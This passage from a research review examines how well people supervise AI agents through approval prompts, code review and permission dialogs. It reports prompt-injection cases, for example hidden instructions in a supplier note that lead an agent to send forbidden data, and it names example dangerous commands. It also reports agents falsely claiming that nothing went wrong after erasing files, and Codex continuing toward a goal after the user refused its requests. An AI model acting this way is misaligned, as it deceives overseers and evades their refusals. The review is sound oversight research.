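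The automated reviewer also blocks some harmless actions. If it wrongly blocks 0.4% of them, as in Anthropic's internal test, that would be about 50 a year, although the agent can often find another way to do the task.

### Reviewers of AI-written code

Anthropic's experiment followed each tester for a single session, but code review leaves a record covering months. When an AI agent proposes a change to a software project on GitHub, a person can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 such reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-proposed changes over seven months in 2025.

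In the earlier half of each reviewer's history, 30.1% of reviews were approvals, compared with 36.8% in the later half. When the reviews are grouped into tenths by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rises from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Over the same range, the average number of comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. About half of the reviewers became more likely to approve, 28% became less likely, and the rest didn't change.

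Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good and reasonably trusted it more. They may have had too much work and approved code to clear the backlog. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely.

The researchers favor habituation over growing trust as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because reviewers whose rates rose the most also tended to cut back most on commenting. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust in the agents would have approved more changes but inspected them as thoroughly as before.

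Comments don't measure very well how carefully reviewers inspect code, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss. If the code improved, a reviewer who read it as carefully as before would approve more of it and comment less. All four main agents in the study received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

They checked several alternative explanations. The proposed changes weren't getting smaller. Approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which makes a general loss of standards unlikely but fits improving agents just as well as habituation. Approval of agents' changes also seemed to rise with a reviewer's experience and not with the date, but each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the two effects are difficult to separate statistically.

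The median time between an agent's proposal and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes the time a proposal spent waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. But the increase is consistent with reviewers having more work than they could handle.

The study shows that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience with it, but it doesn't show that this is a mistake. A researcher could test whether it is by planting the same errors in early and late proposals and comparing how many the reviewers find in each.

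Reviewing code is also more deliberate than answering a prompt, and developers who review code carefully may still approve actions carelessly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code is reviewed again before it goes into a product, but an approved command runs immediately, and its effects may never appear in the code.

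These developers could report what they did, so at least some knew they weren't checking. That suggests a deliberate choice more than habituation, although a survey will miss any lapses that people didn't notice.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue or from pressure to finish work. Such approvals are therefore an unreliable record of what users want, which matters for systems that learn from a user's past answers which actions to allow. If someone approved 40 file deletions late on a Friday without reading the prompts, the system would treat those approvals as a sign that this person is happy to have files deleted.

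### Lapses people don't notice in themselves

A user who knows they have stopped paying attention can take a break or turn down a risky task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of generative AI, eight students and four working professionals, about times they had accepted its work without checking it properly.

Some participants skipped the checks deliberately. One said they knew it wasn't good and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realized only later that they had stopped checking. One said that when they were very busy, they might not notice they were working mindlessly. Another realized it when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The same person could skip the checks deliberately on one task and without noticing on another.

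The interviewees also described staying busy without thinking, in a way that looks like supervision from the outside. They kept sending prompts, approved the agent's actions and told it to fix whatever didn't work, but paid attention only to whether the final result ran.

Dissanayake and colleagues then had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, so participants could see something was wrong. In the last two, it contained an error that the check missed. Participants knew from the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

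They fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They handed in faulty code in the other 43, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they had missed an error as when they had fixed one, so they could hardly tell from their confidence whether they had missed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. Often it was the wrong check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example wouldn't reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants obtained evidence that could have exposed the error, but in five of those they looked at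 the evidence and still didn't recognize the problem.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide to whether they had fixed an error than their confidence was. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the task where they had succeeded. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

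A visible failure seemed to make participants more attentive, but only briefly. When a task with a silent error came directly after a visible failure, they fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds, a single success can be enough to undo the effect of a failure, and users of a reliable agent see many successes in a row.

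The participants had minutes to find errors in code, rather than seconds to spot a dangerous action in an approval prompt. One said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The experiment also doesn't isolate habituation, because people missed many errors through weak checks or limited skill. It does show that someone can supervise an agent badly while being active, sincere and confident.

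People who approve a harmful action rarely get a report of the result, though such reports may help them catch more errors. Halfway through their study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, and the share of silent errors participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may account for some of the improvement, but one participant said that learning of an unexpected failure had made them check more thoroughly.

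## Whether users understand what a prompt is asking

A person can read every word of a prompt and still not know what will happen if they agree. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people notice permission requests, understand them and act on them. One Android user they interviewed, when asked to explain what an app on their own phone could do, said they understood "the face value of the words" but not the technicalities.

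Just before installing an app, Android users at the time saw a list of everything it could access, and they could only accept the whole list or cancel. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through advertisements inside apps. They then met 25 others at a coffee shop in the San Francisco area and had them describe what they were doing as they installed a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers didn't mention security, and afterward they asked each person what had been on the page with the list.

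In the survey, only 17.5% of respondents said they had checked the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, four of the 24 people who could install an app without help looked at the list of permissions. Ten knew the list was there but didn't look, and ten didn't know the page listed permissions, including two who thought it contained legal terms.

The survey also quizzed each person with three multiple-choice questions from a set of 11. Of the 302 people who answered all three, eight (2.6%) got them all right. An answer counted as right only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong ones. Only 21% of answers met that standard, but 53% included at least one correct option, so many people had a rough idea of what a permission allowed but were wrong about its limits. For example, the permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services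 that cost you money". Almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (32%) as knew that it let the app place calls (35%).

People did only somewhat better with an app they knew. The coffee shop participants explained the permissions of an app they had used recently, and on average 39% of their explanations were fully correct. Asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One participant, whose app did have that permission, asked the researchers what it meant and repeated the explanation correctly, but still said the app couldn't send messages.

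Eleven others made the opposite mistake and thought the app could send texts, often because they assumed that access to the internet or phone calls allowed it. To rule this out, they would have needed to know that sending texts required a separate permission, one of more than 100 in Android.

People can also refuse a request they don't understand. Five participants described apps they had rejected because of the permissions, but one of the five couldn't explain any permission correctly and another explained only two out of seven. Whether someone refuses or approves a request is therefore weak evidence of whether they understood the danger.

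Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks instead of resources. To learn which risks people care about, Felt, Egelman and Wagner (2012), in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, asked 3,115 smartphone users how upset they would be about each of 99 risks from 54 things an app might be able to do. They then discussed the risks with 41 users, who found the lowest-ranked ones merely annoying but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked. The ranking measures how much an event would upset people, not how likely it is, but it gives designers a reasonable basis for deciding when to interrupt someone.

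In *How to Ask for Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) used the survey to sort 83 smartphone permissions. They concluded that a phone could grant 55% of them automatically, because misuse would be easy to undo or only a nuisance. It could grant another 23% through something the user does anyway, such as choosing a photo, which gives the app only that photo. The remaining 22% needed a warning or a dialog.

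### Requests while an app is running

In 2015, Android began asking for permissions while an app is running, as iPhones already did. A camera request now appears when the app tries to use the camera, so the user has some idea why. *How to Ask for Permission* had already pointed out that such dialogs repeatedly interrupt people, which encourages answers based on a quick impression. Agents' approval prompts have the same advantage and drawback.

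Users still often misunderstood permission dialogs after the change. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, showed 359 Android and iPhone users four permission dialogs each and asked what the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% got all four right. This figure isn't comparable with the 2.6% in the earlier quiz, because the questions and participants were different.

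More than 60% of respondents thought a permission allowed at least one thing that it didn't. On Android, for example, 41% thought that permission to take pictures also let an app read the pictures already on the phone. Respondents also missed things that permissions did allow. About three quarters didn't know that letting an app "make and manage phone calls" also gave it the phone's unique ID, which can be used for tracking. The dialog didn't mention the ID, so reading more carefully wouldn't have helped.

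Many users were also unsure when Android would ask for permission. Apps built for older versions of Android still received all their permissions at installation. Shen and colleagues collected settings from 4,636 Android users and found that 62% had at least one such app. When shown the installation notice for one of these apps, 38% of Android respondents wrongly expected to be asked again later.

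Better wording seems to help people understand a prompt. The iPhone's location dialog offered "only while using the app" as an alternative to "always", and about 83% of iPhone respondents understood that "always" included times when the app was in the background. In a 2013 study, before the dialog offered this choice, only 17% of people knew that apps in the background could have the same access as the one on screen. The studies asked different people, but the gap is very large, probably because seeing the alternatives showed people what they were choosing between.

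Shen and colleagues also asked 1,200 people to allow or deny requests from three invented apps before testing whether they understood the requests. Those who understood what calendar access included allowed it 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 66% for those who didn't. The gap for location was five to nine percentage points, and there was no clear difference for contacts. Understanding may make people a little more cautious, but most of those who understood the calendar and location requests still allowed them. That could be a good decision, since an app for finding a shared ride has a use for a calendar.

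### Commands that don't show their effects

A phone permission names one of a fixed set of resources, such as the camera or the contact list. An agent that can run commands may propose almost anything and can produce the same effect in many ways. Someone who has learned that `rm` deletes files may not recognize a deletion in `find -delete` or in a line of Python code.

Phone users can also warn each other about an app's permissions. Six of the 25 people in the coffee shop had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports, and Felt and colleagues hoped that a knowledgeable minority could warn everyone else. One user's warning is useful to others because an app requests the same permissions from everyone. But an agent writes a command for one person's task, so there are no reviews of it.

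Suppose someone asks an agent to get a downloaded project working, and the agent requests permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The first word starts Python, a programming language, and the second is the name of a file containing instructions. A user who knows this understands the whole prompt. The script might install some software and create a settings file, or it might also send the user's login keys to a stranger. The prompt would look the same in both cases, so even an expert couldn't tell the difference from the prompt alone.

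To find out what a command that runs a Python script will do, the user would have to open the script, then check any other files it uses and anything it downloads. They would also need to know whether the agent had edited the script earlier in the session. This could take half an hour, and someone who can't read Python can't do it at all. People who approve such a command are trusting the source of the project, and the prompt doesn't help them judge whether that source is trustworthy.

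The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and nearly all the agents were for coding. The reports covered 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that hadn't led to any known damage.

The researchers identified user review as a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80, actions were approved automatically. In 31, users saw a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do, and some reports involved both problems. Long commands could be as hard to judge as short ones. For example, when a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the result.

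Automatic approval contributed to more reports than uninformative prompts did, but uninformative prompts also give people less reason to keep prompts switched on. The counts don't show how often users misunderstand a prompt, because they leave out harmful commands that users stopped after reading the prompt and damage that users never discovered. The model's errors contributed to 168 of the reports and failures in the agent's surrounding software to 218, so unclear prompts were rarely the only problem.

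### Dangerous commands that players recognized

A browser game provides a much larger set of decisions. Players play the supervisor of a coding agent and approve or deny its commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays on the website Scale X. The average player approved a third of the dangerous commands.

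| Type of command | Example | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Install a package with a name that imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task | Display the login keys for a cloud account | 35.0% |

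Players were best at recognizing destructive commands. They approved commands that exposed login keys about three times as often as destructive ones, perhaps because displaying a file doesn't change it and so looks harmless. But an agent misled by an attacker could then send the keys elsewhere.

The attack players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. The command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script measured the size of the project's code and sent a report to an outside server. Players missed three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

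The game displayed the script's contents just above the prompt. Players who approved it may not have read the contents, or may have read them without understanding them, and the results don't show which. Either way, the familiar name seems to have reassured them.

Players also blocked many safe commands. About 45% refused `rm -rf dist/`, which deletes a folder of generated files that the project can easily rebuild. The same command run on the top-level folder would try to erase the whole computer, so players may have reacted to `rm -rf` without considering what it would delete. 59% refused to let the agent download packages from an internal company server, although this was harmless in the game. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

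For some commands, the right answer depends on the user. Forty-six percent of players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays a file of command-line settings. Some developers keep login keys in that file. A developer would know whether their own file contained keys, but a player had to guess.

The players chose to play a game about dangerous commands, and the game attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so they probably knew more than most users of agents. Time pressure may have made them careless. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, far more than anyone would see at work, and players knew to look for them. The results count plays rather than people, so someone who played several times could have learned the answers.

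Players caught about two thirds of the dangerous commands, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%. The commands were different, but much of the gap is probably because players knew to expect attacks. This makes the game a poor guide to how often people miss dangerous commands in real work. It is more useful for comparing commands, because players faced them all under similar conditions. Players still missed about a third of the threats while looking for them, which suggests that alertness isn't enough.

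### What plain language can add

A plain-language description can translate a command. Most people learn much more from "Let every account on this computer change any file" than from `chmod -R 777 /`. But "Run the project's setup script" only translates `python3 setup.py`, and the user still doesn't know what the script does. Someone, or some program, would have to inspect the script first to give a more useful description.

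A short description also has to leave things out, so whoever writes it decides which consequences users hear about. Felt and colleagues suggested that Android could replace "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". The new wording is easier to understand, but it doesn't tell people that the app can send information to its developer's server, which was one of the correct answers in their quiz.

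Even an accurate description of an action may leave out something the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request is accurate, names the right recipient and is easy to understand, but it doesn't show that the file contains what the user said not to send.

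Hossain and colleagues tested how much more a prompt would need to show. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, showed each group a different kind of prompt, and had everyone judge 12 requests involving email, documents or purchasing.

| What the prompt showed | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
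| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organized around a summary of the consequence | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

People understood more when they could see what had led up to an action, but they took at least twice as long as with a short description. The summary's five-point advantage over the log could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. Half the requests were malicious, so the volunteers had more reason to study the details than someone who sees one bad request a year.

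The summary didn't seem to help when the danger depended on a chain of steps. In those cases, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the summary and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to explain how information passed through several files.

Plain wording doesn't ensure a good decision either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with everyday email and travel tasks in which people explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

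### Who writes the description

People often don't know who wrote the text in a prompt. Apple requires app developers to explain why they want access to something, and the iPhone shows the explanation in its own dialog. Of the iPhone users Shen and colleagues surveyed, 54.7% didn't know that developers wrote these explanations, and most of those users thought the system did. Some interviewees made the same mistake because the dialogs look alike in every app. Developers benefit when users grant access, and earlier research cited by Shen and colleagues found that many developers describe the benefits to the user but not what they will do with the data.

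An agent's prompt can have the same problem. If an add-on's developer supplies the description, a dishonest developer can make a harmful tool sound useful. If the model describes the action it proposed, an attacker who has misled the model may influence both the action and the description.

A description can also mislead without anyone intending it to. In the Scale X game, the agent said that `npm run analyze` would run the bundle analyzer already set up in the project, which was true but left out that the command would also report to an outside server. Among those of the 290 file reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. Right after erasing a file, one agent said that no problems had occurred.

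*Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 115 developers and found that 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63% had doubts about whether agents' descriptions of their own actions were accurate. Nearly half of those asked about prompts said they read them carefully, which offers limited protection if the text is wrong.

A separate program can describe an agent's action without relying on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues draw their summaries from a monitor that records which tools the agent used, which files it read and what it put into new ones. The user can open the recorded events behind each claim. In a test without human participants, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge.

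The seven missed violations are the more dangerous failures, because a user would see a clear summary with no sign of the problem. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead people to rely on it too much. They didn't test whether people would notice a wrong summary, since every summary in their study with volunteers was correct.

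## How users decide whether to allow an action

Once people understand an approval prompt, they mostly decide how to answer by asking whether the request fits what they are doing. For example, they would let a weather app use their location but refuse to let a solitaire game read their text messages. They seldom estimate how likely a loss is and how bad it would be.

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is built around judgments like these. Under this theory, sharing information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting, which cover what the information is, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it and on what conditions. For example, a diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an employer.

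Studies of phone users mostly measure what people expect, which is easier to ask about than norms. Expectations can differ from norms because people may come to expect an intrusive practice once it is common, or find a legitimate one strange when they don't know how an app works.

### Phone requests that seemed out of place

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week in late 2014. The phones recorded every time an app used something protected by a permission. This happened 27 million times, or more than 100,000 times per person per day.

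About 75% of these requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% of cases the screen was off. Many were trivial, such as checks for an internet connection. But apps also looked up people's locations thousands of times a day, and the phone's location icon appeared for only 0.04% of those requests.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. Thirty of the 36 participants said they would have blocked at least one request, for a total of 149 of the 423 requests (35%). For 79 of those 149, they thought the app didn't need the access for what it was doing, and for 49 they considered the data private. They objected to 43% of requests from apps they couldn't see, compared with 29% from visible ones.

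Participants also had to guess from five options what each app had accessed. They guessed correctly for 44% of the requests they would have allowed but only 24% of those they would have blocked, barely better than chance. They tended to object to requests they hadn't expected. Surprise is a useful warning sign, but Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have misjudged what an app needed.

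Some participants judged the same app and permission twice, and their two answers matched only 51.3% of the time. If people refuse 35% of requests, two unrelated answers would match about 55% of the time, so the first answer was almost no use in predicting the second. When the app was visible both times or hidden both times, the answers matched 83.5% of the time. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) therefore proposes that a phone should stop asking only while the circumstances stay similar.

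For *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues asked 157 Americans for their reasons immediately after they answered a real permission request on their own phone. Over six weeks, they allowed 84% of requests. The table shows their most common reasons. They could give several for each decision.

| Reason for denying (272 decisions) | Share | Reason for allowing (1,605 decisions) | Share |
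|---|---|---|---|
| The app shouldn't need this | 41% | I want a feature that requires it | 68% |
| The app should work without it | 40% | I trust the developer | 32% |
| I can allow it later | 40% | The app won't work otherwise | 24% |
| I don't use that feature | 35% | I have nothing to hide | 18% |
| The permission is very sensitive | 21% | Nothing bad will happen | 14% |
| I don't trust the developer enough | 15% | The developer already has this information | 13% |
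| I wanted the screen to go away | 13% | I wanted the screen to go away | 10% |
| Something bad might happen | 6% | The app is popular | 9% |

Fear of harm was among the least common reasons for denying an app's request. People mainly tried to work out what the app needed. Many also denied requests as an experiment, since they could change their minds if something stopped working. Denying an agent's request is just as easy to reverse, but an approval may be harder to reverse if the agent then sends an email or deletes a folder.

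How well a request fits an app's purpose doesn't fully explain participants' decisions. They denied 43% of location requests from travel apps and 11% of those from communication apps, although a travel app has the more obvious use for a location. Still, the reasons they gave are consistent with a much larger study, in which Cao, Xia and colleagues followed 1,719 Android users in 10 countries and regions for 30 days. Those users were more than twice as likely to deny a request they didn't expect.

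People sometimes allow things they don't like. Participants in Bonné and colleagues' study said they minded 10% of the requests they had just allowed. At the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions the researchers asked about. The final survey described the access more concretely, for example as seeing the user's pictures instead of using the phone's storage, so some of this discomfort probably came from people who hadn't realized what they were allowing, rather than from regret.

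### What software practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners in five countries, conducted between June and August 2026, and a survey based on those interviews. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer to most questions.

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Some look mainly at one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). When asked more generally, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so some of them evidently don't read each request carefully.

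| Request | Reaction | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Work in an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| A tool or vendor they trust | More likely to grant | 57.0% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
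| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56.1% |

Respondents act on these sensible priorities. About three quarters check requests to write, delete or gain extra rights more carefully, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. But a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

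The survey answers are better evidence of what people intend to do than of how well they do it. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were often confident about code that contained errors they had missed. The survey also recruited people through professional contacts and online forums about agents, so it probably attracted those with strong views on permissions.

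Even a firm rule about what never to allow is hard to apply, because approval prompts rarely describe actions in the terms users think in. Someone who would never grant access to sensitive data may approve a command that displays a settings file, forgetting that the file contains a login key.

After a user refuses a request, an agent may still pursue the same goal another way. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach complied with the earlier refusals. Agents are designed to try another approach when a user blocks one, which helps if the user objected only to a particular command. But if the user objected to the goal, such as getting into a password-protected account, they need a way to rule out every approach to it, which a "Deny" button doesn't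 offer.

Many practitioners also postpone their judgment. About half (52.3%) check the result once the agent has finished, and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They found that developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passed tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, and they run too late to stop an action that has already leaked a password.

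### "Reading is safer than writing"

Almost every practitioner was more willing to grant read-only access, and for many purposes they are right. Reading a file doesn't change it, whereas deleting the only copy may be permanent. If an agent works on an isolated machine with no internet connection and no private data, mistakenly letting it read something will usually do no harm.

Letting an agent read private data can be harder to undo than letting it delete a file, because the file may have a backup but a disclosure can't be taken back. People outside the software industry seem to recognize this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 such people approved or denied every action of a simulated assistant, including some that nobody had asked for. Twelve approved reading their recent bank transactions, 12 approved reading private messages,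 and the same number approved permanently deleting an old timesheet. Developers may favor read-only access partly because they picture an agent looking at code, which is often less personal than a bank account.

The rule also doesn't cover indirect prompt injection, which reaches the agent through the text it reads. If a user lets an agent read hotel reviews freely but checks every message before the agent sends it, the user's first chance to stop an attack comes when the agent proposes a message.

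Reading and writing aren't always separate actions. An agent can send data out by opening a web page, because the web address can include text that the site's server records. A user who approves a prompt to "read" such a page would also be allowing the agent to send that text.

Letting an agent read content is fairly safe when the user trusts whoever wrote it and the agent has no access to secrets it could pass on. Permission to read doesn't show whether either condition is met.

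### "A familiar tool is safe"

Trust in the developer was the second most common reason for allowing a phone permission, and 57% of the practitioners were more willing to grant requests from a tool or vendor they trusted. A good reputation is useful evidence because an established company has more to lose from stealing data than an anonymous developer, and a tool that has worked well for months is probably competent at its usual tasks.

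Still, a company with good intentions may make a product that does things users don't expect. On the phones that Wijesekera and colleagues studied, Facebook made the most requests out of sight, with more than 36,000 per person per day, followed by Google's location reporting service. Many of these requests were harmless, but users who judged the apps by their familiar names would not have known about them.

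Agents add a further problem, because even an agent with an honest maker and a well-trained model handles material from people the user has never heard of, such as a new supplier email or an add-on. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel booking tool that directs an agent to include the user's passport number for a domestic flight, which doesn't require one. The tool could be malicious, it could have a bug, or an attacker could have taken it over.

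A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If one session in 100 went wrong on average, a user would still have more than a one in three chance of completing 100 sessions without a problem. Users can also count only the problems they notice. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

### "A request that fits the task is safe"

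This rule seems the best of the three because users who follow it consider an action's purpose as well as its type, as contextual integrity requires. They can then notice when an agent has strayed from its task or followed a stranger's instructions. For example, a request to forward a bank statement during a restaurant search should look wrong to anyone who reads it.

People's responses to the simulated assistant show how much the rule helps them decide. During a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip, the assistant proposed seven actions that the user hadn't requested. The table shows how many of the 34 people who reviewed every action approved each one.

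| Action nobody had requested | Approved |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% |

People refused most of the actions that cost money, exposed private information or destroyed something. They readily approved the phone call, presumably because it sounded like part of catching a flight. Approving it may have been reasonable, since the experiment counted anything outside the original request as overreach, and many travelers would welcome the call. But an action can seem plausible without being authorized, and the call would have seemed just as plausible if a planted instruction had supplied the number.

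Whether a request fits also depends on what the user thinks the task requires. Wu and colleagues tested this with about 200 American adults. Participants imagined training a personal assistant. For each task, they chose the data it would need and then decided whether to share various items, some of them unnecessary. Every decision came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. The researchers used the answers to train a system that predicts users' choices.

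| | Participant thought the data was necessary | Participant thought it was unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Data was necessary | Shared 89% of the time | Shared 67% of the time |
| Data was unnecessary | Shared 78% of the time | Shared 38% of the time |

The two columns differ more than the two rows, so people's decisions to share followed what they believed the task required more closely than what it actually required. Someone who wrongly thinks a domestic flight requires a passport number will find the request appropriate. An attacker who controls a booking page can encourage that belief by marking the passport number box "required".

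The experiment is limited because participants weren't sharing their own data, the researchers decided what counted as necessary, and people may have held different beliefs about harmless items than about sensitive ones. Sensitivity mattered in its own right. Participants withheld passport information in 54% of requests and a child's name in 65%, even though a task sometimes required them, so their caution could prevent a booking as well as a theft.

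It is hardest for users to judge whether an action fits their request when it does what they wanted and something more. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed others too. Each edit may have looked like ordinary programming work. To catch the problem, the user would have had to check which project each edit belonged to, which a description like "edit a file" doesn't show.

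### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A user who watches an agent can judge its actions as they happen instead of one prompt at a time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates visitors into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share data, a confusingly worded consent question, or a registration form that looked compulsory but wasn't.

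The 22 participants weren't told what the study was about. Each used eight of the sites alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser, using the other eight. The study counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

In Tang and colleagues' results, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising, averaged over all 16 tasks. They avoided it more often when supervising in 10 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two, although Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each way, so the results for single tasks are rough.

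The average improvement doesn't show that the supervisors contributed much. When the researchers earlier ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 of the 16 sites. It stopped to ask the user on the other five, so those sites are the better test of human judgment.

| Manipulation on the five sites where Operator had stopped to ask | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
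|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looked compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

On average, supervisors avoided the manipulation on these sites 54% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. That is a worthwhile gain, but supervisors still failed to avoid the manipulation in nearly half of the cases where the agent seems to have most needed a person's help.

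Supervisors tended to step in when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and otherwise let it carry on. Many then ended the task, which counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't noticed it. In real use, ending the task would also leave some purchases unmade and forms unsent.

Watching for surprises works badly when the manipulation looks normal. Participants judged the registration form by whether it fit their expectations, and they often accepted it even though it was unnecessary, because so many websites require an account.

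People may also have noticed less of what was on the page when they were supervising. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks when supervising and 59% when working alone. With 176 tasks of each kind, a gap that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five, but participants' comments support the idea. Several said they had looked only at the product Operator chose, including one who said, "I did not even see other ones."

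Following what Operator was doing also took effort. The screen showed its written plan beside its actions in the browser, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed something. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice. One assumed it had picked a product because it was the cheapest, but could not be sure without looking through the alternatives.

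## Rules set in advance

A standing rule takes attention only once, unlike watching an agent or answering its prompts one by one. Someone who decides on Monday that an agent may read their calendar but must never spend money doesn't have to decide again on Friday, when they may be tired or in a hurry.

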